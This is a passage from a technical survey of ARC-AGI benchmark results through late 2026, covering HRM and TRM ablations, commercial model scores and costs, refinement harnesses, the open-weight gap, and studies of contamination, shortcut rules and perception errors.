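HRM attracted wide attention because its designers credited its brain-inspired structure for its results. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) tested that explanation. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2's. The researchers then changed or removed parts of the system and measured the effect on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks.

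*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on a trained copy of TRM that the Foundation had used for verification. The results apply to that copy, and the tests did not include ARC-AGI-2.

| System | Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two networks | Within about 5 points of HRM |
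| HRM | One round of refinement instead of none | Up 13 points |
| HRM | Training on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations only | 31% instead of 41% |
| HRM | 30 variants per task instead of 1,000 | Within about 4 points of the best score |
| TRM | One answer instead of a vote among 1,000 | 29.25% instead of 40.00% |
| TRM | Answer taken after the first of four recursion steps | 38.25% instead of 40.50% |
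| TRM | Blank or incorrect task label | 0% instead of 40.00% |

The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), a later analysis of HRM, likewise treats the two-network structure as inessential, citing other researchers' tests. Repeated refinement mattered much more, but mainly during training. ARC Prize found that an HRM trained with up to 16 rounds of refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained without any, even when both had only a single pass to answer. TRM similarly reached most of its final accuracy after the first recursion step. Training the networks to refine their answers seems to have improved their first answers, which casts doubt on the idea that they solve puzzles by reasoning over many steps.

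The result for task labels follows from the models' design. When HRM and TRM answer a test input, they receive only the input grid and a label that identifies the task and the variant, not the demonstration pairs. During training, the network learns to associate each label with a transformation, so with the wrong label it cannot determine which rule to apply. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label may work like a key that retrieves a stored program for the task, though they did not examine the network's internal workings to check.

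Because of the labels, these systems also cannot attempt a new task until they have trained on its demonstrations, whereas a language model can attempt one immediately. Every test therefore has to include training. ARC Prize's verification run of HRM on ARC-AGI-2 took more than 12 hours.

HRM kept about three-quarters of its score when it trained only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, without the 560 other tasks it normally used. The training data did not contain the answers to the test inputs, so HRM had to extract a rule from a few pairs and apply it to a new grid, as an ARC task requires. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance came from memorising solutions to the specific tasks in the test, but "memorising" is therefore misleading. ARC Prize itself compares the process to CompressARC's and calls it a form of test-time training.

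The experiment did not completely separate learning within a task from learning across tasks, because HRM still trained on 400 evaluation tasks together. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task alone would lower the score to about CompressARC's level, but did not have time to test this. If the guess is right, about half of HRM's 41% depends on training on other tasks.

Voting accounted for nearly 11 of TRM's 40 points without any further learning. It is practical for TRM because the model predicts a whole grid at once. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds per answer, against more than four seconds for a language model with 8 billion parameters. At those speeds, 1,000 answers take TRM about half a minute and would take the language model more than an hour.

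On ARC-AGI-2, the systems that had practised on more puzzles scored higher: about 4% for CompressARC with one task, 7.8% for TRM with 1,280, and 24.03% for NVARC with more than 100,000. The systems differ in too many other ways for this to measure the effect of practice, and NVARC was scored on a different set of tasks. The scores also don't rank the systems by skill-acquisition efficiency. CompressARC scored about a sixth as high as NVARC, but it could be the more efficient learner because it used far less experience and no language model's pretraining.

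## May 2025 to autumn 2026: how commercial models rose from 3% to 85% and beyond

Commercial models, which run without the competition's hardware limits, eventually scored far above its small systems, though they started no higher. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that neither OpenAI's o3 nor the smaller o4-mini scored above 3% when the Foundation first ran them on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025. At the high reasoning setting, both models often returned no answer, so the Foundation left those runs off its leaderboard.

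The table gives the leading models' scores on the semi-private set from that point on. The June 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, and the figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Figures from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores but no costs. A dash marks a missing cost.

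| Date | Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI o3, low and medium | 3% at most | — |
| June 2025 | OpenAI o3, high | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4, up to 16,000 thinking tokens | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4, thinking | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 37.6% | $2.20 |
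| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | — |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | — |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | — |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, max | 90.4% | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | — |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | — |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | — |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | — |

Most of the rise took less than a year. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at great length, scored well above an average human tester's probable score of 60% to 66%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached about 85%.

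In June 2025, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-2 completely unsolved. It argued that the leading reasoning systems all did so poorly because they shared certain limitations, and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. If they did share limitations, companies had overcome or worked around them by February 2026, at least on this test. Companies publish little about their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether this took new ideas or further use of existing ones.

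The later rows need some care because a single row can stand for several settings or models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 90.4% at the max setting and 88.3% at high, but the *Results* page shows only the first. The GPT-6.2 row covers two models, Astra and Sol, without specifying which earned the score.

By autumn the leading scores were too close to rank the models. GPT-6.2's 95.8% equals 115 tasks out of 120, and Claude Opus 5.5's 93.3% in September equals 112, a difference well within the sampling error. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 seem to have reached their limit. Ten entries on the *Results* page share a score of exactly 98.5% and none is higher, so one or two of the test's 100 semi-private tasks may be faulty or ambiguous.

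### How longer reasoning buys accuracy

A model that writes out its reasoning can propose a rule, check it against the demonstration pairs and revise it before answering. In the two-by-two task described earlier, where the one coloured cell fills the grid, the process might run like this:

1. The model proposes "fill the grid with the colour of the top-left cell". This fits the first demonstration but fails on the second, where the top-left cell is black.
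2. It revises the rule to "fill the grid with the colour in the left-hand column". All three demonstrations now fit.
3. It applies the rule to the test input, finds nothing but black in the left-hand column, and revises again to "fill the grid with the only colour present". This fits everything and gives four green cells.

A model that answered after the first step would be wrong, and so would one that stopped as soon as its rule fitted every demonstration. Checking rules against the demonstrations therefore removes many bad ones but not all.

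Commercial models produce reasoning of this kind. Chollet and colleagues print an excerpt in which Claude Opus 4.5 identifies a puzzle requirement that its solution breaks, then turns to other arrangements. In another, the open model QwQ 32B proposes that each input row appears three times in the output, then starts checking this against the third output row. These selected excerpts show that models correct themselves, but not how often the corrections lead to the right answer.

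More proposals give a model more chances to find the right rule. Suppose a model proposes the right rule one time in five and always selects it when it does. Its chance of success is 20% with one proposal, 67% with five, 89% with ten and 99% with twenty. Each further proposal adds less than the one before. Extra proposals don't help on a task whose rule the model never produces.

Companies can use the extra computation in several ways. A model can write one very long chain of reasoning, or it can assemble a better chain from parts of others, perhaps with a second model grading them. It can also write many chains separately and choose the most common answer. ARC Prize describes all these methods but notes that outsiders cannot be sure which company uses which. OpenAI's o3-preview, which sampled up to 1,024 answers per task, probably relied partly on the last method.

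Chollet and colleagues use task 4cd1b7b2 from ARC-AGI-1 to show that higher reasoning modes write more even when the task doesn't require it. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on the task, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the first would cost a tenth of a cent and the second $1.38. Since 96 tokens leave little room for trying out rules in writing, Gemini 3 Pro must have done most of its reasoning inside the network.

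The extra reasoning matters more on harder tasks. The Foundation tested several 2026 models at more than one setting. The table's figures come from the *Claude Opus 5* page, ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. Kimi K3 is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Low | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 12.4% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 46.0% | 56.0% | 61.4% |
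| Claude Opus 5 | not listed | 88.3% | 90.4% |

Each company defines its own settings, so "low" for one model may involve more reasoning than "low" for another. For Kimi K3, though, changing only the setting raises the ARC-AGI-2 score almost fivefold, while the ARC-AGI-1 score rises only from 65.7% to 94.5%.

The gains also flatten as thinking time increases, as expected from the arithmetic. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this pattern as typical. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 62.22%, 71.67% and 72.08% at three effort levels, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The top two scores differ by half a task. Timeouts spoiled the run at the max setting.

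More reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The Foundation lists which of the 120 public evaluation tasks Claude Opus 5 solved at each setting. The model solved eight tasks only at max and three only at high. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the results don't establish that max was better.

### Refinement loops outside the model

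A developer can also build the cycle of proposing, checking and revising into software around the model. Chollet and colleagues call any such cycle a refinement loop and treat it as the main theme of 2025. The term covers revising programs written in Python or plain English, as well as the competition winners' test-time training, which revises a model's weights.

The Berman and Pang programs that scored 29.4% and 26.0% in September 2025 are refinement loops of the written kind. Each has a language model generate many candidate solutions, checks them against the demonstrations, and uses the results to guide the next round. Berman's candidates are English instructions, which can express a vague idea such as "the odd one out", but a model has to carry them out and may make mistakes. Pang's are Python programs, which a computer executes exactly. His software also builds up a library of useful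 routines that later searches can build on. That may help explain why his run cost about $4 per task and Berman's about $30, although the two also differed in other ways.

A related system, SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, won second prize for papers in the 2025 competition. It searches for programs in a similar way, then fine-tunes the language model on the record of that search to make the model better at searching. ARC Prize reports that SOAR scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made programming language or a collection of human solutions.

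### The Poetiq harness

The company Poetiq built its refinement loop around commercial models and released the code. Poetiq did not train Gemini 3 Pro or change its weights. In outline, a harness of this kind works as follows:

1. The software sends the model a task and asks for a possible solution.
2. It checks the solution against the demonstrations, whose correct outputs it already has.
3. If something is wrong, it returns the solution to the model with feedback and asks for a better one.
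4. It repeats the cycle until a solution reproduces every demonstration or the budget runs out, then applies the best candidates to the test input.

The second step works because the demonstrations let the software find errors without having the answer to the test input. Chollet and colleagues say such loops need a model that already has enough knowledge of the kind of problem, and a source of reliable feedback. A company deciding whether to open a new factory, for example, has no solved cases it can use to check its plan quickly.

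In the Foundation's verified test, the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%.

| | Gemini 3 Pro alone | With the Poetiq harness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 31% | 54% |
| Cost per task attempted | $0.81 | $31 |
| Cost per task solved | $2.61 | $57 |

The 23-point gain means about 28 more tasks solved. The extra spending over the whole set was about $3,600, or about $130 for each additional task. These were presumably the harder tasks, which the model alone could not solve reliably.

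It is unclear how much of the gain came from refinement, because the harness cost 38 times as much to run as the model alone. A fair control would spend the same $31 per task on independent attempts by Gemini 3 Pro and choose among them by vote. Any advantage the harness still had would come from the feedback.

Poetiq reported similar results using the harness with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. It later reported 75% with GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. That figure is the company's own and doesn't come from the semi-private set, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.2's verified 52.9%. Poetiq says GPT-5.2 needed no special training or adjustments, so the harness seems to work with different models. It may not work on different problems. One observer objected that the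 approach was specific to ARC, and Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement harnesses they had seen as domain-specific.

### Model or system

Poetiq's 54% is the score of Gemini 3 Pro and the harness together. The model supplied all the ideas about what a rule might be, but a programmer decided that it should test them, what feedback it should get and when it should stop. Under Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalisation, those decisions count as the programmer's work. They are a modest contribution compared with writing a routine for each puzzle, since checking an answer against the examples would help on many problems. For a customer who builds nothing around the model, the 31% is a better guide than the 54%, which reflects what the model can do with help.

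The distinction is less clear than it looks in the two columns, because a commercial model is already a system. A company may run several chains of reasoning and pick one before returning an answer, and the customer sees only the result. Gemini 3 Deep Think passed Poetiq's verified score by 30 points within months, and its long reasoning may do much of what Poetiq's harness did from outside the model.

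The Foundation has since had the same argument over ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive games. Each game takes many requests to the model, so the information retained between requests matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Foundation's software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then ran the model through its own interface, which retains the reasoning and summarises older material. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings allows fair comparisons.

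The effect was large for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software preserved its full reasoning. The second run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Foundation now publishes both kinds of score under separate labels.

Memory between requests matters much less for ARC-AGI-2 because a model can see a whole task and answer it in one request. A standard test without a harness is therefore fairer on ARC-AGI-2 than it was on ARC-AGI-3, although it still favors companies that have built more checking into their services.

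### Comparison by cost

Because extra computation can raise accuracy, ARC Prize insists on reporting cost alongside accuracy and says, "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." It plots score against cost and looks for systems on the Pareto frontier, where no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. In June 2025, o3 at its high setting scored 6.5% at $0.834 per task. o4-mini was just off the frontier, scoring 6.1% at $0.856. o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55, nine times the price of o3.

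Before the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% for the same cost that had bought 6.5% in June. In July 2026, V4 Flash 0731, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 61.4% at four cents per task. It beat the Poetiq harness's score from about eight months earlier at less than a seven-hundredth of the cost.

DeepSeek's model uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. This partly explains its low price. Kimi K3 scored almost the same, 60.4%, but cost $1.59 per task, about 40 times as much. Prices also depend on what each company chooses to charge, so this difference doesn't show that Kimi K3 did 40 times as much computation.

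The Foundation estimated that a person could do the work for $2 to $5 per task. DeepSeek's model got about the same share right as the average tester for about $0.04 per task. This fits poorly with the Foundation's report on the 2025 competition, in which Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but that greater efficiency would require fundamental science and new ideas. Measured by price, the efficiency gap at the average person's level of accuracy closed within eight months.

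However, the cost per task excludes the training behind a model's skill, so a low cost doesn't make the model an efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

### The open-weight gap

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, contributed a good deal to the fall in price. But in mid-2026 most of them were far behind closed models on ARC-AGI-2. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a verified score of 22.8%. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, scored 36.5% on 15 July, six days after the closed model GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. The gap between Inkling and GPT-5.6 was 56 points on ARC-AGI-2 but only 18 on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

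One explanation is that open-weight models reasoned less well, a weakness that would show on the long, interacting rules of ARC-AGI-2 but not on easier benchmarks. The other explanation is that their developers had done less training aimed at this test or at similar puzzles. Companies with closed models had been reporting ARC scores at launch since 2025 and had a commercial reason to improve them.

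If weaker general reasoning were the whole explanation, models of similar overall ability should have similar ARC-AGI-2 scores. The table compares verified ARC-AGI-2 scores with July 2026 values from the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results from a range of tests. The values for the two Inkling models come from The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

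| Model | Weights | General index | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | 60.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Open | 50 | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 50 | 60.4% |
| Inkling | Open | 41 | 36.5% |
| Inkling Small | Open | 40 | 40.1% |

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model have almost the same score on the general index but are nearly 39 points apart on ARC-AGI-2. Both Inkling models beat GLM-5.2 on the puzzles despite scoring well below it on the index. Among these models, general ability is a poor predictor of the ARC-AGI-2 score. Openness in itself doesn't seem to matter much either, since Google's closed Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek's open model have the same index score and practically the same ARC-AGI-2 score. Part of the apparent gap in July came from comparing the strongest closed models with open ones that were weaker overall.

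Vals AI (2026), another testing company, provides a second matched pair of models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.86% on the company's own index in September and Kimi K3 scored 57.81%, but on ARC-AGI-2 they scored 72.9% and 60.4%.

These comparisons favour the training explanation but do not prove it. A general index includes coding, factual knowledge and office tasks, so GLM-5.2 could be good at those and still be bad at inferring rules. The reasoning setting may also matter, since Kimi K3 would have scored below GLM-5.2 if the Foundation had tested it only at the low setting.

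Training aimed at the puzzles can produce differences of this size. NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model, trained on many synthetic ARC puzzles, scored 27.64% on hidden tasks in 2025, while NVIDIA's general-purpose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% in October 2026. This gap doesn't show that NVARC's model was the better reasoner overall. Closed companies' models could have gained from similar training, and ARC Prize suspects that they were trained on a lot of ARC-like material, intentionally or not. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what each model was trained on, or test the models on puzzles that require similar reasoning but look nothing like ARC.

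The gap narrowed soon afterwards. Kimi K3 set an open-weight record the day after Inkling's result, and DeepSeek narrowly beat that record on 31 July. According to the ARC Prize results page, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 65.8% in August. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September, and a revised version reached 78.1% five weeks later.

In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, 14 points behind GPT-6.2. In July, Inkling had been 56 points behind GPT-5.6. If Inkling 2 Small's weights are open, like those of the company's earlier models, it was then the best open-weight model, and open models were about nine months behind closed ones, since Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% in February.

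The company's smallest new model, the open-weight Inkling 2 Mini, scored 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2, although Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it only 20 on its general index in November. It is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, much as the Tiny Recursive Model does. This design may suit grid puzzles well, or the company may have trained the model on more of them.

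## 2025 to 2026: tests of whether solvers learned the intended rules

An ARC score counts correct grids. A correct grid is good evidence that the solver worked out the task's rule, but it can mislead in four ways. The two-by-two task described earlier, in which the one coloured cell fills the grid, gives a small example of each:

- The task leaked, and the solver had already seen the answer, four green cells.
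- The solver trained on many similar puzzles and recognised a familiar type. It then had much less to work out than a solver meeting the idea for the first time.
- The solver found a shortcut, a rule that fits the examples but isn't the intended one. ARC's files store black as 0 and the other colours as 1 to 9, so "fill the grid with its largest number" works here. It could fail on a background that isn't black.
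- Two errors cancelled out. A solver that settles on "copy the colour in the left-hand column" should fail on the test input, where the green cell is on the right. If it also misreads the grid and places the green cell on the left, its answer is correct.

A wrong grid can also be misleading, because the solver may have the right rule but mistake green for blue or get one cell wrong when writing the answer. Either error results in a score of zero.

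Researchers have looked for these problems mostly on ARC-AGI-1 and on simpler puzzles in the same format, so little of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2 itself.

### Leaks and familiar puzzles

The semi-private tasks could have leaked from the companies that receive them for testing, but such a leak can't explain every high score. The competition winner scored 91.25% on the private tasks, which those companies never see.

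Chollet and colleagues say that another problem, knowledge overfitting, is affecting both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so hidden tasks expose the problem. But a reasoning model can adapt what it knows to somewhat different tasks, so one that has absorbed a lot of ARC material may do well on hidden tasks it has never seen if they resemble the public ones closely enough. The designers wanted public scores to predict hidden ones, which requires the two sets to be similar, but that similarity also makes practice on the public tasks more useful.

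Their evidence comes from the Foundation's test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would both be right one time in 90. Gemini had almost certainly been trained on ARC data and recognised the format from the digits alone.

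The excerpt doesn't show that this knowledge improved any answer, because knowing a colour's name is little help in finding a rule. Chollet and colleagues think knowledge overfitting does help models, but say they cannot measure how much or tell whether companies caused the overfitting deliberately. They also credit the same models with some genuine fluid intelligence.

There is evidence that some 2026 models saw ARC tasks in training, but no evidence of how this affected them. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Claude Opus 4.6 trained on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks. Companies are free to train on these tasks and on synthetic puzzles like those that helped NVARC win in 2025.

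Vahdati and colleagues likewise could not tell whether larger models scored higher because of better reasoning, contamination or tuning to the benchmark. They suggested comparing versions of the test, because scores for every kind of system fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. That gap has since nearly closed for the leading models, which score up to 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. But companies have had more time to train models on ARC-AGI-2 material, so the smaller gap doesn't show whether the models reason better.

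### Replacing the digits with symbols

One experiment, reported in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), tested ARC-AGI-2 directly. It comes from the group of Melanie Mitchell, one of the academics who review the Foundation's testing policy. The researchers replaced each digit in the public evaluation tasks with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so the change leaves every rule intact. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version at its medium reasoning setting.

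| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The average fell by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 8 on ARC-AGI-2, where the drop was only about nine tasks but a third of the model's score. Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks.

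Another explanation is that models have read far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation marks, and would handle digits better even if they had never seen an ARC task. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the same substitution in grid problems unrelated to ARC. The study is also preliminary and covers only one model, GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That model kept most of its score without the digits, so familiarity with them explains at most part of its success. Nobody has published the same test for the 2026 models that score above 90%.

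### The rules that models state

Mitchell's group has also asked models to explain their answers to puzzles from ConceptARC. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced this set because a correct answer to one puzzle is weak evidence that a system has grasped a concept. The set has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480, and the designers meant the tasks to be easy for people.

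Beger and colleagues gave these puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one attempt per test input. Each model had to return a grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the concept the designers had in mind, unintended if it fit the demonstrations but relied on something else, or incorrect if it didn't fit the demonstrations. When four researchers classified the same 192 rules separately, pairs of researchers agreed 85% of the time on average.

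The group compared the models' answers with those of online workers in the 2023 ConceptARC study. The table gives the models' results when they received the grids as text, at the medium reasoning setting and with Python available, whereas the workers saw the grids as pictures.

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% | 73% |
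| Of the correct grids: | | | | |
| – intended rule | 72.7% | 80.3% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| – unintended rule | 20.9% | 9.5% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| – incorrect rule | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| – missing or unclear rule | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too vague to classify. If all of those people had used unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they had used such rules as often as the people who explained theirs clearly, it would be 9%, which seems more likely.

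Many of the models' shortcuts used the digits that represent colours. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test input. In another task, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the rarest values and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

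More test inputs don't always expose a shortcut. In one task, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that encloses it). A shape partly hidden by others has gaps, so this rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all three test inputs. It would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible.

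In 6% to 9% of the models' correct answers, the grid was right but the rule was wrong. This is the study's closest measure of luck and errors that cancel out. In one task, the only plausible answers were a line along the top or a line down the right-hand side, so a model that didn't know the rule could be right half the time.

Shortcuts do lower scores. The study's percentages imply that o3 stated an intended rule for about 275 of the 480 test inputs and got 96% of those grids right, but got only 55% right for the roughly 137 inputs where it stated an unintended rule. If shortcuts failed as often on ARC-AGI-2, a model scoring 95.8% could have relied on them for at most about 9% of tasks, or 21% if it tried a new shortcut on its second attempt. The rate at which shortcuts fail on ARC-AGI-2 is unknown. Its rules are longer and interact more than ConceptARC's, which probably makes a shortcut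 less likely to produce the right grid by accident. Beger and colleagues accept that shortcuts may work less well on other ARC tasks than on ConceptARC.

A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid. The researchers found that rule and grid matched in over 90% of cases, but a model could have reached its answer another way and then written a rule to fit it. The rules also varied between runs. When 48 of the test inputs were run three times, each model's rule got the same classification every time in only 54% to 56% of the cases the researchers could compare.

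The models in this study date from 2025, and the group has not published the same analysis for ARC-AGI-2 or for 2026 models.

### Right rules behind wrong grids

The same study shows that a model can identify the correct rule and still produce a wrong grid. When given pictures instead of text, the models scored far lower but often still described the intended rule.

| Pictures, with Python | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
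|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Intended rules | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |
| Answers with visual errors | 49.1% | 59.7% | 77.3% |

Even when they gave the intended rule, o3 produced a wrong grid about half the time and Gemini about four-fifths of the time. The models misjudged the grid's dimensions, put objects slightly out of place or converted colours to the wrong digits. Without Python, which let it use image-processing software, o3 scored only 5.6%. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only GPT-4.

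Models also lose points on text because they can't write the answer down properly. Claude Sonnet 4, without Python, rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted grids in the wrong format. On counting tasks, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%, but on "clean up" tasks o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. The answer to a counting task is often a single row or column, while a clean-up task requires reproducing almost the whole input. Such errors could have lowered early scores on ARC-AGI-2, which has larger grids, as they did in Ray's experiment with the hole-counting task.

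Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that perception is the main obstacle in such puzzles. They tested this by splitting the task into two steps. First, a model described each picture in words without seeing the others, so it could not infer the rule by comparing examples. Then a model solved the puzzle using the descriptions and the original pictures.

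The researchers used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has ARC-like tasks on small grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver must work out which drawings share a concept, and in ACRE, which objects switch on a light.

| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

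On ACRE, the weak model LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% when it worked from picture descriptions written by the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 93.0% alone. Most of the difference between the two models on this test therefore came from how well they described the pictures.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong: seeing the demonstrations, inferring the rule, seeing the test input or applying the rule. They attributed about 80% of failures to perception. On Mini-ARC with pictures only, 39 of the 44 failures in their sample were perceptual.

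Counting only the first error exaggerates the role of perception, because a model that misread a picture might have failed to find the rule anyway. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 of the 39 perceptual failures, but reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13, so total failures fell by only seven. GPT-4o still got four-fifths of the whole set wrong. The descriptions may also supply part of the reasoning, since deciding which cells form an object is often part of solving an ARC puzzle.

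*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* supports the view that visual processing matters. Its system, VARC, treats each task as turning one picture into another and uses a standard image-processing network. VARC was trained only on ARC data and scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training.

Mitchell's group and Wang and colleagues did not test how well models read pictures of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the models they used date from 2025 or earlier. Their results apply only loosely to the Verified Leaderboard, where models receive tasks as digits rather than pictures. The models there still have to recognise shapes in rows of digits, but the scores of late 2026 make it unlikely that perception is a major obstacle.

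### PotARCin and the reuse of a rule

A person who understands a puzzle can normally explain its rule, spot a mistake in someone else's answer or make up another example. PotARCin tests whether models can do the same. Its name refers to "Potemkin understanding", in which a model answers standard questions about a concept correctly but fails closely related ones.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell use two programs for each task. A generator produces new examples of the rule, and a verifier computes the correct output for any input. With these programs, a computer can mark five tests. The right-hand column of the table shows each test applied to the two-by-two task.

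| Test | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program for the rule | Code that finds the coloured cell and fills the grid with its colour |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule | Reject a red cell with a blue output |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair | An orange cell and an orange grid |
| Editing | Repair a faulty pair | Correct an output with one black cell |
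| Inversion | Find an input for a given output | Put one red cell on black for a red grid |

The researchers made faulty pairs in several ways, including changing colours, damaging the verifier program and borrowing wrong answers people gave in H-ARC. They ran five models twice on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, mostly at low reasoning settings. Each model always saw the task's original demonstrations. The "All five" figure is the share of tasks on which a model passed every test.

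| Model | Ordinary ARC answer | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 88.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 38.6% |
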